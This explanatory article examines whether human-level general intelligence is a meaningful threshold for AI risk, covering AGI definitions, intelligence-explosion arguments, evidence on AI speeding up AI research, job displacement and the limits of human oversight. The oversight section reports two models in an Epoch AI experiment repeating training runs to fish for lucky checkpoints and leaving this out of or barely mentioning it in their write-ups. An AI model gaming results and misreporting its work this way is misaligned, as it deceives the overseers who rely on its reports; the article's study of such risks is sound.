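# Is human-level general intelligence a meaningful threshold for AI risk, and does anyone know how to build it?

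## What is meant by human-level general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek both aim to build one. Many writers on the risks of AI think the most serious dangers begin when AGI arrives. But people disagree about what would count as AGI, and some think the term is meaningless.

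Both views were in the news on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already argued in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that there is no such thing as general intelligence in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for instance,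 learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

People disagree about whether the danger from AI changes when a system reaches human level, whether anyone knows how to build such a system, and whether anyone can predict when it will happen. Clear definitions will help, because some of this disagreement is confusion over words, but they won't settle everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement over dates. It also found that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

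### Generality and performance

*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) distinguishes generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, from performance, which is how well it does them. The paper contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow because it beats every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word in a passage of text). Those models were general but weak, since they would attempt almost anything a user typed but did much of it badly.

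Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned the distinction into a grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Its two dimensions are performance (depth), which is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The examples below show where they placed the systems of 2023.

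| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
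| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators | None |
| 4: Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI, so chess programs serve as the example of a brilliant specialist. They assign a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, for example, they judged ChatGPT "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made it Level 1 overall. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of people who are literate and fluent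 in English.

The grid also shows how widely definitions of AGI differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, because generality is the key property. Morris and colleagues match that usage to Level 1, most older definitions to Level 2, and OpenAI's to Level 4.

The grid is unfinished as a measuring instrument. Scientific American pointed out that the paper does not list the tasks, specify how many a system must perform to count as general, or provide a way to compare its performance with that of humans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid has only two columns, narrow and general, with nothing in between. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and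 say that firm ones would need a standard set of tests. The grid works best as a vocabulary because it makes people who say "AGI" specify how well a system performs and on how wide a range of tasks.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, but few people noticed. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. The book, published in 2007, described AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding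 and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones it did not know about when it was built. That description doesn't mention human-level ability. Legg and Goertzel also popularised the simpler idea that has lasted, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

The people who took up the term "AGI" wanted to return their field to its original aim of building broadly capable machines. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers thought their colleagues were now training computers for single tasks and forgetting that aim. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as an insult to everybody else, since it implied that work on narrower problems was frivolous. Goertzel's circle has held a yearly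 AGI conference since 2008.

The meaning then narrowed to leave out physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robotics proved difficult, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) recounts that most of the field narrowed its definition from everything a person can do to everything a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable part of that.

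OpenAI's 2018 charter, which belongs to the last stage, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, still used this wording to explain what the company meant by the term when it launched Astra. For some years the term also had legal force, because a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on AGI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that he was confident about how to build AGI. By August, Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*, was quoting him as saying that AGI is "not a super useful term".

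### Three families of definition

More than 20 definitions of AGI and related ideas were in circulation by 2025. An essay that year in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter that criticises hype about AI, sorted them by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour on tests. The essay argues that each kind has a fatal flaw. The categories are useful even if that is wrong, because claims based on each kind of definition have to be checked in very different ways.

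OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition by effects. To check whether a system meets it, someone would first need a list of the paid work that people do and a way of weighting it, since "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. Then they would have to compare machines with people doing that work in real companies and hospitals. AI Snake Oil objects that nobody can test this in a laboratory, because the result depends at least as much on laws and institutions as on the system. For example, society will not let an AI system run large experiments on people by itself, so the system cannot outperform a medical researcher, however capable it is. The list of valuable work also changes, because once machines take over a task it becomes cheaper and people shift to work that machines cannot yet do.

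One way to fix this is to ask what a system could do if people let it. Morris and colleagues recommend this approach, and Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems "capable of performing most economically valuable work" at human level or above. Legal limits on a system's use then don't affect whether it counts as AGI. But testers have to simulate real work well enough for the results to be trusted, and AI Snake Oil doubts that anyone can do so before the technology has spread through the economy. That doubt seems strong for a job like nursing and weaker for one like programming, which is already done on a computer.

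Older definitions are based on a machine's inner workings. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things, a claim he rejected. Checking it would require an accepted way to tell understanding from a good imitation, and Morris and colleagues note that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. The test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 uses behaviour as a stand-in for inner workings. A judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In practice, the test has mostly shown that people are easy to fool.

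The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the whole internet. It would read far less than a person does and learn better from it. This claim about what goes on inside a system is easier to examine than some others, because researchers can at least measure how much text and computing power a model used.

Most definitions today are based on how systems behave in tests. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a prominent one in 2025. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, a system counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard psychological theory of human abilities to score systems in ten areas.

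Burnell and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a fair check of this sort would require. They divide cognition into their own list of ten faculties: perception, producing outputs such as speech, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would write several tasks for each faculty, vary their format and difficulty, keep them private so no system could have seen the answers in training, and have outsiders audit them. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it beats.

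The result is a profile of ten numbers. Burnell and colleagues do not name a score at which AGI begins, and they say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They also consider existing tests inadequate. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas are public.

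The result of any such procedure depends heavily on whom the system is compared with and what tools it may use. Morris and colleagues compare it with people who have the skill being tested, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with adults in general. A chess program at the median of all adults would lose to almost anyone in a chess club. Language models on their own are mediocre at chess, but AI Snake Oil points out that one with internet access can download a chess engine and play superbly. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

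The AI researcher François Chollet raised a deeper objection in 2019, arguing that such tests measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. Chollet's alternative, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. But the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." In the same article, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that people can learn little from the usual test results about what a model can do in the real world. Test-based definitions can therefore be checked before a system goes into use, but they are a poor guide to what will happen when it does. Definitions based on a system's effects describe what happens in use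 but are hard to check beforehand.

### Related terms

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. In the DeepMind grid, it is the general system at Level 5. The pioneers of AGI distinguished AGI from superintelligence. They expected machines to surpass people, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Newer usage often conflates AGI with superintelligence. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) says AI reaches AGI when it performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which is superintelligence or very close to it.

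Surveys of AI researchers use other terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are stricter than OpenAI's definition, which uses "most" instead of "every" and leaves out cost. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, even though the two sound nearly the same.

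A definition can also leave out the comparison with humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, regardless of how well they perform them. This covers today's chatbots whether or not they count as AGI.

Jaggedness means that AI systems exceed human level at some tasks and fall below it at others that seem easier. Science News gives the example of models that answered doctoral-level science questions correctly but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4 (released in 2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57% on the ten-area framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. Such models did well in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but poorly in long-term memory storage and speed.

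An overall percentage can hide such gaps, because a strong result in one area makes up for a weak one elsewhere. If the rule instead demands human level in every area, a system doesn't qualify until its weakest ability reaches that level, and by then it may be far beyond people in the rest. Two testers looking at the same scores could therefore disagree about the year in which human-level AI arrives.

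## Why was human level expected to be where the danger begins?

The year AI reaches human level matters for safety only if something changes that year. Writers on AI risk have usually pointed to one of three changes. Machines as able as people could design better machines, which could design still better ones. They could do any worker's job, so employers and governments would no longer need people. And the people overseeing them could no longer reliably tell whether the machines' work was sound. In each case, "human level" is shorthand for a narrower ability that a machine might acquire long before it matches people at everything else.

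### The intelligence explosion

The oldest of these arguments comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The danger is that the machine might not be that docile, and people would have very little time to find out.

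With the starting point lowered to human level, as later writers often have it, the argument goes like this:

1. People can design machines that are better than the ones they have.
2. A machine that matches people at designing machines can do so too.
3. The machine it designs will be better still at design, and can repeat the step.
4. So machines far beyond human ability will follow soon after the first one that matches human designers.

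Good's argument applies to any machine that can design machines, even if it is bad at other things. He used generality only to guarantee that ability. Today the relevant ability is AI research, which means thinking up changes to how models learn, writing the code, running experiments and judging the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone of this kind called the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. A system could pass that point and still be very bad at other work, such as nursing.

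The weak spot in Good's argument is the word "soon". Suppose the first such machine takes 12 months to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each step also needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second step takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. Infinitely many steps would fit into 48 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process. But if each step needs three times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better at research. An explosion happens only if the machines' speed grows faster than the work each step requires, and Good's premises don't guarantee that.

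In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled a system's rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. He also defined a "crossover", after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. That point depends on the system's share of the research, so a test of general ability would not locate it. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

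### When machines do part of the research

In practice, machines take over research one part at a time, though the argument above treats it as something a machine either can or can't do. Amdahl's law, a simple formula used in computer engineering, gives a rough idea of the effect of this partial automation. It is named after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computers in 1967.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours. AI then does a share *f* of the work instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 100 × (1 − *f*) hours, so research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

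| Share of work automated (*f*) | Hours left, out of 100 | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Normal |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

This table supports the concern that AI could be dangerous well short of AGI. Research doubles in speed when AI does half the work, even if the AI is useless at the other half and at everything outside research. A company that waited for AGI before taking precautions could already be doing research ten times as fast as before. METR (2026) raised a related objection in its review of a risk report that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published in February 2026. It said the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before anyone had fully automated it.

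But the table also supports the view that the dramatic consequences are further away. Automating the first 50 hours only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% automation saves just 9 more hours and makes research another ten times faster. If people must still do one essential task that takes up a tenth of the time, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

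Whether automating the last human tasks requires AGI depends on what those tasks are. Developers could automate fiddly but narrow tasks, such as getting code to run on unusual hardware, without building anything very general. But tasks that call for broad judgement about which questions are worth asking, or whether a surprising result is real, may require something close to AGI. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear which kind remains. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Even a few decisions can take up much of the time or determine whether the rest of the work was worth doing.

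The formula also ignores the time it takes to run the automated work and check the results. Suppose this takes a fifth of the time people used to spend on the same work. Automating 90% of a 100-hour project would then leave 10 hours of human work and 18 hours of running and checking, which makes the project about 3.6 times as fast. But the formula can also underestimate the speedup, because researchers change what they do when some tasks take less time. Someone who once had time to try two ideas a week might now try twenty.

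### Computing power as a limit

AI research also needs computers, both to train the final model and to run the experiments that lead up to it. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help speeds up research but does not by itself give a company more chips or data. Linch adds that the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. The physicists also had to wait for enormous factories to produce the uranium and plutonium.

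In the formula, waiting for an experiment counts as work that AI has not automated. If 20 of the 100 hours are spent waiting, research can never go more than five times as fast, even with no people involved. One of the main disagreements about the intelligence explosion is whether the limit is that rigid. A better researcher might learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or see in advance that an experiment isn't worth running. Extra thinking could then partly make up for a shortage of chips.

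### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details of the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

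The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the earlier figures understate how good Anthropic's models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic was nearer 1.3 or 3.

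Faster progress alone would not show that a feedback loop had started, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though it thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. From the table, we would expect this at an intermediate stage, when AI does a large share of the work but people still do the parts that limit the overall pace.

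Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for the explosion argument. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR has some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

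In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's study by suggesting that Anthropic may instead have got a one-off benefit from training models to reason, meaning to work through a problem at length before answering, a year or so after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

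This explanation fits the public data well, and it might also explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other developers. It conflicts with METR's view of what is sustaining the acceleration now, but METR's reasons are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace, and that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. But those scores don't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which involves a lasting change of pace. More data from both companies over the next year should help, since a second acceleration at either would be hard to attribute to the arrival of reasoning models.

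If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

- A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast to double the total while computing power grows at its usual rate. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
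- Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing power for experiments, work must then speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
- Researchers find the easiest ideas first. After several months of faster progress the remaining ideas are harder, which pushes the figure up to perhaps 10 times.

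Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain and says the true figure could plausibly be much higher or lower. The estimate matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. But METR's review of the February risk report warned that people struggle to give calibrated answers to questions like this, so the match is only weak support for the estimate. A tenfold speed-up would correspond to 90% in the table.

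OpenAI has instead measured how often its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) finish the research work that staff assign them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

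The 46% figure is a success rate on tasks of a particular length that people chose to hand over. It leaves out projects that take weeks and the work of deciding what to do, and OpenAI is reporting on itself, so it would be a mistake to put the figure into the formula as the share of research that OpenAI has automated. But the rate doubled in seven months, and people who think AI research is far from automation have to explain why it would stop rising.

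Their best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether AI can do a whole research project by itself. They chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on that method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

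Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but only 15% after adjusting for its much slower training. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest after rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

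The test compared the models with only one human method, which was a published success, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would also have failed. But the result suggests that in autumn 2026 the leading public models could not replace a good research team from start to finish.

This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can help people work much faster without being able to do the whole job. The formula shows that a doubling requires far less than full automation. It remains uncertain whether this acceleration will lead to further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent it over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

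*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's study is strong evidence for the first stage, because a moderate improvement in the models seems to have added a lot of labour. On the second stage, a doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power is evidence against economists who think the scarcer input always sets the pace, but computing power could still become the limit later. On the third stage, Davidson has become only slightly more optimistic about how much progress a given effort produces. Davidson therefore expects companies to automate AI research sooner than before, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Others forecast much shorter timelines from the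 same study.

### Replacing workers

Another reason to expect danger at human level is economic and political, and does not depend on machines improving themselves:

1. Governments and employers look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply would end that need.
3. People whom nobody needs have little to bargain with, because a strike or a refusal to serve no longer costs anyone much.
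4. So most people would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines, or on the machines themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes an argument of this kind. The relevant ability is doing a job well and cheaply enough that employers stop hiring people for it. Of the three arguments, this one has the strongest case for requiring full generality, because its complete form applies to every worker. As long as machines can't do some essential jobs, the people who do those jobs can still withhold their labour, and their wages may even rise. Many jobs are physical, so the complete form also requires good robots. Full automation of labour would therefore be a better marker than AGI, which most current definitions limit to mental work.

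Current systems are some way from this even in office work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. An employer could not replace someone with a system that meets about two-thirds of the requirements, but might hire fewer people and have them finish what the system starts.

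But people lose bargaining power one occupation at a time. A lorry driver loses it when lorries can drive themselves, even if machines still can't perform surgery. Workers in a few occupations also protect everyone else, because they can refuse orders. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government with machines that could do the work of soldiers and police would not face that obstacle, even if those machines couldn't teach a class. So the worst political effects could arrive well before machines can replace every worker.

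### Checking the machines' work

The remaining argument concerns the people who are supposed to keep AI under control:

1. Developers make AI systems safe partly by having people check their work and correct it.
2. This succeeds only if the people can find the faults.
3. A machine as able as its checkers can produce work with faults that they miss, whether by accident or because its training has rewarded work that merely looks good.
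4. So from that point on, checking can no longer establish that a system is safe.

Researchers call the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check "scalable oversight". The ability that matters is producing work whose faults the checkers can't find in time, which varies by field and with how easy the results are to judge. No person plays chess as well as Stockfish, and even a grandmaster may not understand why one of its moves is good, but anyone who knows the rules can see which side won. But people might need ten years to discover that a pension reform plan was bad, even if a mediocre system wrote it.

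Human level is therefore a poor guide to when oversight fails. Oversight might still work after AI passes human level, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still confirm the solution in a minute, and checkers can use AI tools too. Oversight might also fail before AI reaches human level, because machines can produce work faster than people can check it. A programmer who could find every mistake in a thousand lines of code would miss some in a million lines.

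The Epoch AI experiment gives an example from systems clearly worse than the human researchers they competed with. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Oversight worked in this case, but it took skilled people's time. Owen and Bye caught the repeats by going through the submissions carefully, and they point out that having to do so undercuts the value of using AI for research.

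As automation advances, companies have more reason to skip human checks. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 5 hours of checks that only people can do. When AI does half the work, dropping the checks cuts the project from 50 hours to 45, which is hardly worth the risk. When AI does 90% of the work, dropping them cuts it from 10 hours to 5, which doubles the speed of research.

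## Is human level a useful line for managing AI risk?

If the dangerous abilities can arrive before or after AGI, people who wait for AGI before taking precautions may take them at the wrong time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, make a broader complaint. In "AGI is not a milestone", an essay from May 2025, they argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, nobody in business, government or AI safety would have a reason to do anything differently. (Contracts that mention AGI, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, are an obvious exception.)

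### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will be able to observe the arrival of AGI, because no particular level of ability has special significance, and it will have no immediate effect on the world. Many people instead imagine its arrival as something like the first nuclear test. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and its use helped to end the war within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a "Manhattan Project for AGI" misguided, since a government could not tell when it had reached the goal or how much more it needed to spend.

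But the history of the bomb includes another threshold, closer to what worries people about AI. In December 1942, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, Enrico Fermi's team assembled a pile of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom set off, on average, at least one more. A chain reaction dies out below that point and grows above it. The physicists knew they had reached it only because they had neutron counters. If AI research can feed on itself in the way Good imagined, it might have a similar threshold, one that matters a great deal but can't be seen without the right instruments.

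Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They doubt that AI can speed up its own improvement without limit, partly because of costs and partly because researchers crowd around popular ideas and ignore the ones that would lead to breakthroughs. But they say they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for this kind of self-improvement. They object that a definition of AGI can't replace such a system, because an AI could qualify as AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without qualifying. This objection applies less to definitions that include research among the tasks.

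### How fast AI spreads

A technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, a process called diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread after the main technical advances. Companies had to develop useful products, retrain their staff and reorganise their work, and governments had to write new rules. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for so long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, so they don't think AGI would cause sudden mass unemployment or let one country dominate the others. They estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a gap that matters little if the effects take decades.

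The evidence from 2026 on whether AI has transformed the economy is mixed. People have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports $10 billion for OpenAI in the same quarter. But the two companies' combined revenue comes to about $108 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1% of world output. Spending understates what AI is worth to its users, but it would have to understate it by a very large amount for AI to have transformed the economy already.

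Adoption also varies widely between fields. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) found that students at 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used the AI tutor built into their lessons from Khan Academy, an education charity. By contrast, Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind one of its products in three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Programmers already work on computers and can test the code AI writes, so they face fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor list.

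Slow adoption of AI is much more reassuring about unemployment than about the other dangers. Millions of employers must adopt AI before it replaces most workers, but a single group can use it to carry out a cyberattack. A few companies would be enough to accelerate AI research, and they get to use their new models before anyone else does.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people who worry about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to. The same model can do far more damage with a company's bank password than in a chat window.

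Their example of the confusion is a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The description begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. It then adds taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can choose to keep AI as a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to want that oversight for commercial reasons, as the makers of self-driving cars have, and they want regulators to step in where those incentives are too weak. So they reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control.

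Amodei agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But he is more worried, because many organisations may soon be able to build powerful systems and some may choose badly.

People also tend to give AI systems more power once the systems are good enough to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their essay that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel. By December 2026, OpenAI was offering its $20-a-month subscribers agents that could browse the web, send email and make purchases through the users' own accounts (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Users chose to connect those accounts, but few would have done so if the agents had been as unreliable as those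 of 2024.

AI companies are making the same choice about their own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic warns investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", and that those processes may become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives to prevent this outcome, but Anthropic describes it as a risk of its business plan.

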